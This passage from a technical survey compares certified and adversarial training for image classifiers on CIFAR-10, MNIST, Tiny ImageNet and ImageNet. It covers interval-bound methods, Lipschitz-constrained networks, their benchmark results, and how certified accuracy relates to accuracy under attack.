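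Certified training does well at the larger radii when compared with PGD training alone. All six certified methods beat PGD training on MNIST at 0.3, and SABR and MTL-IBP slightly outperform it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 0.18-point lead on CIFAR-10 is too small to show a real advantage, since SABR's certified accuracy at that radius had a standard deviation of 0.62 points across training runs.

Certified training trails the better of the two adversarial methods in every column, by about 0.4 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 6.4 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 4.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Its apparent tie with PGD training at 8/255 is therefore due in large part to PGD training doing poorly there.

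### Does certified accuracy rank networks by attack accuracy?

The six certified methods rank in the same order by certified accuracy and by attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MNIST at 0.1 and Tiny ImageNet. At the larger radii, the two rankings agree less well, with rank correlations of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.38 on MNIST at 0.3.

The 0.77 is weak evidence because most of the differences behind it are under a point. CROWN-IBP trails, but the other methods are within 0.30 points of each other in certified accuracy and within 0.63 in attack accuracy. When Mao and colleagues averaged certified accuracy over three training runs, STAPS moved from fifth place to first.

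At 2/255, the rankings by certified accuracy and attack accuracy agree perfectly, partly because the two measures are so close. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and attack accuracy is an upper bound. For these six networks, the bounds are at most 3.3 points apart, while certified accuracy ranges over 8.4 points, so the two rankings could hardly differ much.

The agreement disappears when the two adversarial methods are included. They have the highest accuracy under attack at 2/255, but their certified accuracy is about zero. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation is about −0.16 at 2/255 and 0.04 at 8/255.

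The "about zero" figure comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier certified within its time limit. If those images were a random sample, certified accuracy could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Every certified method on CIFAR-10 scores higher than that at both radii, so the two adversarial methods would very probably stay at the bottom of the ranking. A faster verifier or a longer time limit could change the ranking.

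The verifier matters even among the certified networks. Mao and colleagues also certified the six networks for 2/255 with two fast but incomplete methods, plain interval bounds and CROWN-IBP's linear bounds.

| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
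| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Interval bounds rank the networks in the reverse order of their accuracy under attack, a rank correlation of −1. For the same networks and perturbation set, the correlation is −0.94 with CROWN-IBP's bounds and 1 with the complete verifier. An incomplete verifier mainly measures how much training has simplified a network, and here the networks that training simplified least are the most robust.

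The PGD-trained network may be the next case in this progression. It has higher attack accuracy than MTL-IBP's network, and even the complete verifier cannot handle it within the time limit. Certified accuracy therefore predicts attack accuracy only among networks for which the verifier can decide most inputs.

The choice of complete verifier seems to matter little for such networks. Mao and colleagues compared two complete verifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and found only 15 images that one certified and the other did not.

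The six networks also succeed and fail on many of the same images. At 2/255, the verifier certified 4,311 of the 10,000 images for all six networks and 2,350 for none. If the networks failed independently, the expected counts would be 507 and 35. The remaining third of the images therefore accounts for all the differences in certified accuracy among the networks.

### Fewer unstable neurons make attacks more accurate

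The small gap between attack and certified accuracy suggests that attacks rarely miss an adversarial example on a certified network. Mao and colleagues attribute this to lower loss fragmentation. A loss is fragmented when many unstable neurons, which switch on or off within the perturbation set, break it into small pieces. The gradient at one point is then a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the set. If no neuron switches, every score difference is linear, and a single gradient step finds the perturbation that reduces it most.

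They estimated fragmentation by taking 50 random points in the perturbation set around an image and counting the neurons that were active at some points and inactive at others. This gives a lower bound on the share of unstable neurons, because sampling can miss some of them. Interval bounds give an upper bound.

Adversarial training reduced fragmentation compared with ordinary training, and certified training reduced it much further. On MNIST at 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as the EDAC network. For the six certified CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the sampled share of unstable neurons ranged from 0.97% with IBP to 1.53% with MTL-IBP, and the upper bounds ranged from 1.26% to 3.42%.

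Among these six networks, the gap between attack and certified accuracy grows with the share of unstable neurons (rank correlation 0.94). It is 0.11 points for IBP and 3.28 points for MTL-IBP. This fits the explanation, but unstable neurons also make verification harder, so the gap may widen both because attacks miss adversarial examples and because the verifier fails to certify some robust inputs. MTL-IBP usually trained best with a one-step attack, which also suggests that weak attacks suffice.

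MTL-IBP has the most unstable neurons of the six certified methods and also the highest accuracy under attack, so low fragmentation does not make a network more robust. Fewer unstable neurons do make the measured accuracy under attack more trustworthy, whether it is high or low.

### Certified losses as a remedy for catastrophic overfitting

Mao and colleagues tuned the certified methods for certified accuracy, not for accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues tuned certified losses for accuracy under AutoAttack on held-out images, to find out whether an interval bound can improve adversarial training when no certificate is needed.

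They first addressed catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness in networks trained on single-step attacks. They trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell to nearly zero about halfway through training, and at 24/255 it was already zero by the third pass through the data. Adding an interval-based term to the loss prevented the collapse at both radii, whether the term came from MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs, a penalty of their own that takes less computation.

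They then replaced FGSM with N-FGSM, a stronger single-step method. N-FGSM adds random noise from a box twice the usual size, takes a full step of ε along the sign of the gradient and does not clip the result. It still collapses on CIFAR-10 at large radii, but it did not collapse when combined with the interval-based terms. At 24/255, all three combinations beat PGD-5, which is adversarial training with five attack steps, on the same network.

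An interval bound helps here because it covers the whole perturbation set. If the loss is high anywhere in the set, the bound stays large, so training cannot reduce it by lowering the loss only at the points the attack returns.

Networks from the earlier certified-training literature show that an interval term can either raise or lower accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 with the single-step attack used for most of those networks, but without any interval term. AutoAttack then reduced its accuracy to 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and MNIST at 0.3, whereas the best published networks with an interval term had 36.50% and 94.02%, respectively. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with the attack alone did not collapse and reached 74.46%, compared with 69.33% for the best published network. The published networks had been tuned for certification, which probably explains part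 of the five-point loss.

Adding an interval loss does not always prevent the collapse. On SVHN at a radius of 12/255, N-FGSM collapsed only when combined with MTL-IBP. In a deep network, the interval loss can be so large that its weighted term either has almost no effect or overwhelms the attack loss. On CIFAR-100, the interval terms prevented the collapse but considerably reduced accuracy under attack at smaller radii. ELLE, which directly encourages local linearity, did much better there.

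### ForwAbs

The two extra network runs that interval bounds require are a substantial addition when the attack takes only one step. ForwAbs, short for "forward pass in absolute value", needs only one additional run. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, drops the biases and ReLUs, and passes the width of the input box through the result:

d_1 = 2ε |W_1| **1**,  d_k = |W_k| d_(k−1).

Here **1** is a vector of ones, and d_k contains an upper limit on the width of each interval after layer k. For a network with n layers, the training loss is

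L_ForwAbs = L_attack + λ · (sum of the entries of d_n).

In the earlier example with margin 1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1), ForwAbs and IBP give the same output width. The input x lies between −1 and 1, so its interval and both hidden intervals have width 2, and ForwAbs adds the two hidden widths to get 4. IBP's interval of [−1, 3] also has width 4, because neither ReLU changes its input interval. If the hidden neurons computed x instead of x + 1, each ReLU would shrink its interval from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. IBP would then give a width of 2, but ForwAbs would still give 4.

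The penalty expands to 2ε times a sum over every path from an input value to an output, where each term is the product of the absolute weights along the path. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute weights individually, so it ignores how they combine along a path. De Palma and colleagues tested a strong ℓ1 penalty, and it did not lower the IBP loss nearly as much.

The widths multiply from layer to layer, so the right value of λ depends strongly on depth. For the runs at 24/255 with the short training schedule, the chosen values were around 10^−8 for a five-layer network, 10^−10 for CNN-7 and 10^−24 for the 18-layer network. This makes λ hard to tune. An early search on the five-layer network covered only large values, and the selected one gave high certified accuracy but low attack accuracy.

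### Pure IBP at large radii

De Palma and colleagues' most surprising result is for plain IBP, which uses no attack during training. They trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs and compared IBP with several attack-based methods. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. PGD-10 is adversarial training with ten attack steps, and Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM as their attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
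|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |

IBP is more than ten points behind PGD-10 at 8/255, slightly ahead at 16/255 and 1.6 points ahead at 24/255. The lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs, but the 95% confidence intervals at 24/255 do not overlap.

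A stronger attack could not reverse the result at 24/255. Interval bounds alone certified 16.56% of test images for the IBP networks, more than the 15.14% that the PGD-10 networks classified correctly under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the IBP networks must have been more robust on average on these images.

This win has little practical value. Both methods score only a few points above the 10% that a constant classifier gets, and IBP's clean accuracy at 24/255 was 23.51%, compared with 39.99% for PGD-10. The table also doesn't include training with more than ten attack steps, which might close the gap, since going from five steps to ten added 2.8 points at 8/255 and 3.7 at 24/255.

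The same experiments test whether a low IBP loss, the quantity that bound training minimises, predicts accuracy under attack. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between low IBP loss and high accuracy under attack is −0.14 at 8/255, 0.71 at 16/255 and 0.83 at 24/255. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255 it is −0.03. With six methods, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does.

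At 8/255, all five attack-based methods reached attack accuracies between 37% and 40%, although their IBP losses ranged from about 20,000 to 1.9 million. IBP training gave a loss of only 1.92 but the worst attack accuracy. At 24/255, N-FGSM had the highest IBP loss and had collapsed, which accounts for much of the correlation. At large radii, a very high IBP loss can therefore be a sign of a failing attack, but lower losses are a poor guide to which networks are good.

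### Why the studies disagree

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured nearly equal accuracy under attack for CNN-7 networks trained with IBP (35.48%) and PGD (35.93%), but De Palma and colleagues measured 29.43% for IBP and 40.14% for PGD. The two results cannot both hold for the methods in general, so the training details must matter.

De Palma and colleagues attribute part of the difference in PGD results to regularisation. They used weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that is standard in adversarial training, while Mao and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty. For IBP, training length may matter more, since Mao and colleagues trained for 240 passes through the data and De Palma and colleagues for 160. On this evidence, tuning either approach well adds several points, and well-tuned adversarial training still performs better at 8/255.

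At 24/255, CNN-7 trained with PGD-10 did worse with longer training, reaching 16.03% after 30 passes with a short schedule but only 15.14% after 160. IBP led PGD-10 by 1.6 points in the long runs, but by only 0.7 when compared with PGD-10's better short run. Exp-IBP barely changed between the short and long schedules, at 14.50% and 14.79% respectively.

Interval bounds work less well on deeper networks. Before training, the average IBP loss at radius 24/255 was about 10^4 for the five-layer network, 9 × 10^5 for CNN-7 and 2 × 10^16 for PreActResNet18. With the short schedule, Exp-IBP's accuracy under attack fell from 15.26% on the five-layer network to 14.50% on CNN-7 and 13.67% on PreActResNet18. PGD-10's accuracy stayed between 15.28% and 16.03%, so its advantage over Exp-IBP grew from almost nothing to about two points. Plain IBP could not train PreActResNet18 at all with the usual short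 schedule.

The number of classes seems to matter too. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, PGD-10 beat every certified method, including those that had beaten it or come close on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-100 certificate requires a positive bound against 99 wrong classes instead of nine, and De Palma and colleagues attribute the worse trade-off to the larger number of classes. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the separate effects of more classes and fewer examples remain unknown. Adversarial training also did better on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, in both studies that used that dataset.

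Differences in what the networks were tuned for explain another part of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Exp-IBP tuned for accuracy under attack used an interval-loss weight of 0.005 and reached 38.44%. The best published network from this family used a weight of 0.5, chosen for certification, and reached 36.50%. Comparisons that tune only for certified accuracy therefore understate how well certified losses can defend against attacks. The lower weight also kept clean accuracy at 76.30%, but interval bounds then certified none of the test images, so tuning only for accuracy under attack may leave no usable certificate.

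The best amount of interval regularisation depends on the perturbation radius. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, the networks with the highest certified accuracy at small radii had the loosest interval bounds. At large radii this pattern disappeared, and weakening the regularisation too far could reduce certified accuracy. Methods close to adversarial training therefore do better at small radii. At 16/255 and 24/255 on CIFAR-10, strong interval regularisation is less of a disadvantage relative to the alternatives, because attack-based training is much less effective at those radii.

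### The records at 8/255

The gap between the best accuracy under attack and the best certified accuracy is much larger than the gap on CNN-7. RobustBench lists 73.71% as the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large residual network trained with 300 million synthetic images. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first. The second entry scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

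The best network in CTBENCH with interval-based training has a certified accuracy of about 35.4% at this radius, about 38 points below the record. Most of that gap has little to do with certification. The table goes from the record to a certified network in four steps.

| Network and training | Accuracy at 8/255 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% under attack | |
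| Best ResNet-18 without extra images | 52.48% under attack | −21.2 |
| CNN-7, EDAC | 42.48% under attack | −10.0 |
| CNN-7, SABR | 36.11% under attack | −6.4 |
| CNN-7, SABR | 35.34% certified | −0.8 |

About 31 of the 38 points separate networks trained without certified training. The first 21 reflect a smaller network and the absence of the synthetic images. The next ten reflect a still smaller network and differences in data augmentation and other training details. Only about six points separate adversarial from certified training on the same network, and less than one separates attack accuracy from certified accuracy.

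Other RobustBench entries help separate the effect of network size from that of training data. One method trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images and reached 58.50% with PreActResNet-18, 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with WideResNet-70-16, so size alone added 7.6 points. An earlier WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra images reached 57.14%, nine points below the version with synthetic images, but other training improvements contributed to that difference.

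The leaderboard also includes a certified five-layer network trained with CROWN-IBP. It ranks 92nd of 99, with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proved accuracy. Its low rank reflects its size as well as its training method. But certified training cannot simply be applied to the larger networks, because interval bounds become much looser with depth, so in practice some of the advantage from size is available only with adversarial training.

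Recent work tries to narrow the remaining gap by learning from adversarially trained networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* trains a certified network to imitate a more robust but uncertified one. It reports gains at small radii comparable to the best recent advances in certified training, with some extra computation for training or verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also trains a certified student from a teacher, and uses CNN-7 for both, so differences in size don't affect the comparison.

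The best certified accuracy at 8/255 is higher than interval-based training achieves. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves this radius out of its comparison of improvements because methods based on Lipschitz bounds are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. The gap between the best accuracy under attack and the best certified accuracy is therefore somewhat smaller than 38 points.

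## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant for the whole network applies to all images, whereas an interval bound holds for one image and one radius, so a verifier has to compute a new bound for every new image. Lipschitz networks use layers that keep this constant small by design, so the remaining task in training is to produce large margins.

### Multiplying the layer bounds

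If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. For a network F with K layers,

Lip(F) ≤ Lip(f₁) · Lip(f₂) · … · Lip(f_K).

In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. It equals the largest singular value of W. A ReLU never increases distances, so its constant is 1.

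The product is often far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Take a network with two inputs and the layers

W₁ = diag(2, 0.5), W₂ = diag(0.5, 2),

where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Both spectral norms are 2, so the product bound is 4. But with a ReLU between the layers, the network computes

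W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)),

whose true constant is 1. Ten such blocks in a row have a product bound of over a million and still a true constant of 1.

Ordinary training does little to keep the product small. The two CIFAR-10 networks with matching clean accuracy in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a better estimate of the constant would not give an ordinary network a useful guarantee either, because its training never pushed the decision boundary away from the images. In their example, a ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07.

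### A certificate from one forward pass

For the Euclidean norm, the guaranteed radius is

r = m / (√2 · L),

where m is the margin. The earlier guarantee had 2 in place of √2 because its L limited each score separately. Here L limits the length of the change in the whole score vector. If that length is c, one score can fall and another rise by c/√2 each, which changes their difference by √2 · c.

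The Lipschitz bound L is fixed once training ends, and the margin comes from the same forward pass that makes the prediction. Certification therefore takes one forward pass and a division, with no separate verifier. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Papers on these networks usually report results at that radius and at 72/255 and 108/255.

Most of the guarantees are in ℓ2 because rotations and reflections preserve Euclidean length and form a continuous family that training can search. The only square matrices that preserve every ℓ∞ length are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs, and training can't gradually change one into another.

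Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞ shrinks the certified radius by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have Euclidean length ε√d. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of slightly less than 2/255. Covering 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 and, with L = 1, a margin of 2.46. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) plots networks' margins on training images, and none is above 2.0. The Lipschitz methods that lead at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 bound their layers in the ℓ∞ norm directly.

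### Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so every layer has Lipschitz constant 1 and the product of these constants is also 1. This product can still be a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. In the two-layer example, the matrices become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1), which give a bound of 1 but a true constant of 0.25. The network's output therefore changes at most a quarter as fast as the bound allows, and its margins are correspondingly small.

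An orthogonal matrix avoids this waste because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Parseval networks, an early attempt, added a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. Brau and colleagues note that such a penalty brings the weights close to orthogonality without guaranteeing it. Most later designs compute W from unconstrained parameters by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Lai and colleagues use the block reflector

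W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. The block reflector subtracts twice this projection from the vector, which reverses the component in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector's length stays the same for any V, so gradient descent can change V freely. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula to each spatial frequency after a Fourier transform. The block reflector needs no iterative approximation, unlike two earlier orthogonal layers. Such approximation can leave a layer slightly non-orthogonal and make its certificate invalid.

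In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) drop the formula and train the orthogonal matrices directly. Each update is a small rotation, and once per pass through the data they remove accumulated rounding errors. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. So they replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels, and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. These more efficient methods let them train networks with one to two billion parameters.

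### Sorting activations

Orthogonal layers preserve distances, but a ReLU between them does not, since it maps all negative values to zero. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which splits a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves the length of the vector and the size of the backpropagated gradient.

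The absolute value function shows how sorting and ReLU activations differ when each layer has norm 1. The first layer can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. Sorting the pair in descending order gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) combines these into exactly |x|. With ReLUs instead of sorting, the best that two such layers can produce is |x|/2, which halves the margin and the certified radius because the slope is halved.

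ReLUs work again if the layer also passes its input through unchanged, because x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that these residual networks, like GroupSort networks, can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Both results cover functions with a single output, and whether they extend to networks that output several class scores is an open question.

### Putting the radius into the loss

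A network with constant 1 can still have tiny margins, so the training loss has to reward large ones. GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an artificial class to the scores:

F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ ŷ of F_j(x) + √2 · L · ε,

where ŷ is the predicted class. If F_⊥ is below the top score, the margin exceeds √2 · L · ε and the image is certified at radius ε. Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, and L = 1. At 36/255, the artificial class scores 1.7 and the prediction is certified. At 108/255, it scores 2.1 and wins, so the certificate fails. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the artificial one, which never counts as correct.

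Later losses are more selective about which margins they enlarge. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, sets a separate offset for each rival class. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after an offset is subtracted from its score. This factor approaches zero for images with large margins, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

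### When the bound is wrong

The radius is inversely proportional to L, so an underestimate of L produces false certificates. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues also describe an audit in which Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificate allowed.

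### Clean and certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network with block reflector layers, and LipNeXt is its strongest successor. The table gives both networks' CIFAR-10 results with and without extra training images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
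| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, BRONet reached 49.3% clean and 37.6% certified accuracy, or 52.3% and 40.7% with synthetic images. LipNeXt reached 57.0% and 41.2% without synthetic images. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Neither paper reports attacks on ImageNet, so LipNeXt's robust accuracy at 36/255 could be anywhere between 41.2% and 57.0%.

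### The gap to attack accuracy

Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a smaller BRONet. Its clean accuracy was 81.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.3% on CIFAR-100 and 41.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
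| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72/255 | 28.7% | 41.0% | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 19.4% | 35.5% | 16.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.2% | 36.3% | 7.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72/255 | 19.7% | 31.7% | 12.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 108/255 | 12.3% | 27.5% | 15.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows from 6.2 points at the smallest radius to 22.2 at the largest. On all three datasets, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is close to accuracy under attack at twice that radius: 69.9% against 69.7%, 40.0% against 41.0%, and 29.2% against 31.7%. This suggests that the certified radius is typically about half the distance at which an attack succeeds.

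Loose proofs probably account for most of the gap. The certificate is computed as if the margin fell at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary, so it understates the distance to the boundary if the margin falls more slowly anywhere along the way.

The gap is even wider after conversion to ℓ∞. The larger BRONet, trained without synthetic images, kept 68.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 2/255. Its ℓ2 certificate covers less than 42.5% of images at that attack size, because certifying 2/255 in ℓ∞ requires an ℓ2 radius slightly above 108/255. The 68.8% is a little higher than the 67.69% of MTL-IBP, the best certified method in CTBENCH, though the networks differ. At 8/255, BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0%, far below the figure of about 35% for networks trained with interval bounds. Training for a small ℓ2 ball thus gave good protection against small ℓ∞ attacks but not against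 large ones.

### Comparison with ℓ2 adversarial training

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (*LiST*, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several fixed values of the Lipschitz bound L and compared them with networks trained adversarially using PGD. Their method, LiST, adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. An offset in the loss can then push the network toward larger margins. They measured attack accuracy with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14.

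| Training | Clean | Certified, 0.14 | Attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99% | not computed | 61.88% |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 34.52% | 43.29% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 63.06% | 53.04% |

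The adversarially trained network is more accurate than the best Lipschitz network, by 8.8 points under attack and 10 points on clean images. The Lipschitz network with L = 32 nearly matches its clean accuracy but is 20 points less accurate under attack.

BRONet's accuracy under attack is 76.1% at radius 36/255 and 69.7% at 72/255, higher than the 70.2% and 61.4% that De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured for adversarial training. But their adversarial training was weak, and the networks differ. The ResNet-18 comparison is better evidence because it keeps the general architecture the same, and it clearly favours adversarial training.

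### Whether the rankings match

The seven Lipschitz networks in Chiron and colleagues' table rank in the same order by certified accuracy as by attack accuracy, even though the radii differ. However, the networks are similar, and most differ only in L. The sizes of the differences also don't match, since certified accuracy falls by 61 points between L = 4 and L = 128, while attack accuracy falls by 19.

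The two measures agree less well across networks of different designs. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, report both at 36/255 for CPL, SLL, the smaller BRONet and LipShiFT. CPL and SLL are residual networks. LipShiFT is a vision transformer that replaces attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, with channel shifts.

| Network | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
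| LiResNet, synthetic images | 87.0% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| BRONet | 81.1% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| LipShiFT, synthetic images | 73.6% | 65.2% | 66.5% |
| CPL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 71.3% |
| LipShiFT | 71.8% | 63.2% | 65.0% |

Certified accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy has a slightly higher one, 0.94. Attacks at this small radius lower accuracy by only about three to seven points, so the ranking by clean accuracy mostly stays the same under attack. For example, CPL certifies fewer images than SLL but has higher accuracy under attack because its clean accuracy is higher.

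LipShiFT's certified figures also call for some caution, because Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by the share of units that dropout keeps during training. This is valid only if the network's outputs shrink by the same factor at test time.

Much as with interval training, certified accuracy ranks similar Lipschitz networks well, but it cannot rank them against adversarially trained networks, which are more accurate under attack but have no useful product bound.

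### Why clean accuracy is lower

A small Lipschitz constant cannot by itself prevent accurate classification, because rescaling the scores changes L without changing any label. The approximation theorems and the classifier that Yang and colleagues constructed for separated classes also support this. Particular layers may still be too restrictive, as the ReLU example shows, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of any accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt reached 92.7%. Chiron and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 92.95%, though it was trained without synthetic images.

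In Chiron and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy rose from 63.14% to 88.55% as L went from 1 to 128. The loss explains more of this rise than the bound itself does, because a network can be rescaled to any L without changing its labels. Cross-entropy depends on the absolute size of the differences between scores. With L = 1 these differences stay small, so even correctly classified images keep a high loss, and training continues to enlarge their margins at the expense of harder images. Chiron and colleagues note that dividing the scores by a temperature in the loss has the same effect as changing L. The temperature and the offset therefore determine how much clean accuracy training gives up for larger margins.

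Refining the loss function matters less. On ImageNet, logit annealing raised LiResNet's clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity. They show that an upper bound on the networks' Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, shrinks as L shrinks. This gives a lower bound on the average margin loss on the training set, so a network cannot give every image a large margin. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) similarly argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than they would need just to fit the data.

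Experiments with larger networks support the capacity argument on ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels on a 400-class subset, clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on CIFAR-10, enlarging the network further without extra data improved clean accuracy and reduced certified accuracy, which suggests that the amount of training data had become the limit.

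*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why robustness needs more data. For any number of training examples, it constructs problems in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both robust and accurate. In these problems, the sign of one feature always reveals the label, but small perturbations can flip it. The other features are large enough to resist perturbation, but there are too few examples to learn how they determine the label. The construction is artificial, but Brau and colleagues report that, in the same work's CIFAR-10 experiments, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

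Synthetic images also raised BRONet's clean accuracy by 5.6 points and its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12.0 points. Data and the choice of loss therefore seem to be the main causes on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, capacity matters too, and LipNeXt's 57.0% is still far below the 84.19% of the ordinary Swin Transformer discussed earlier.

### Tightening the bound locally

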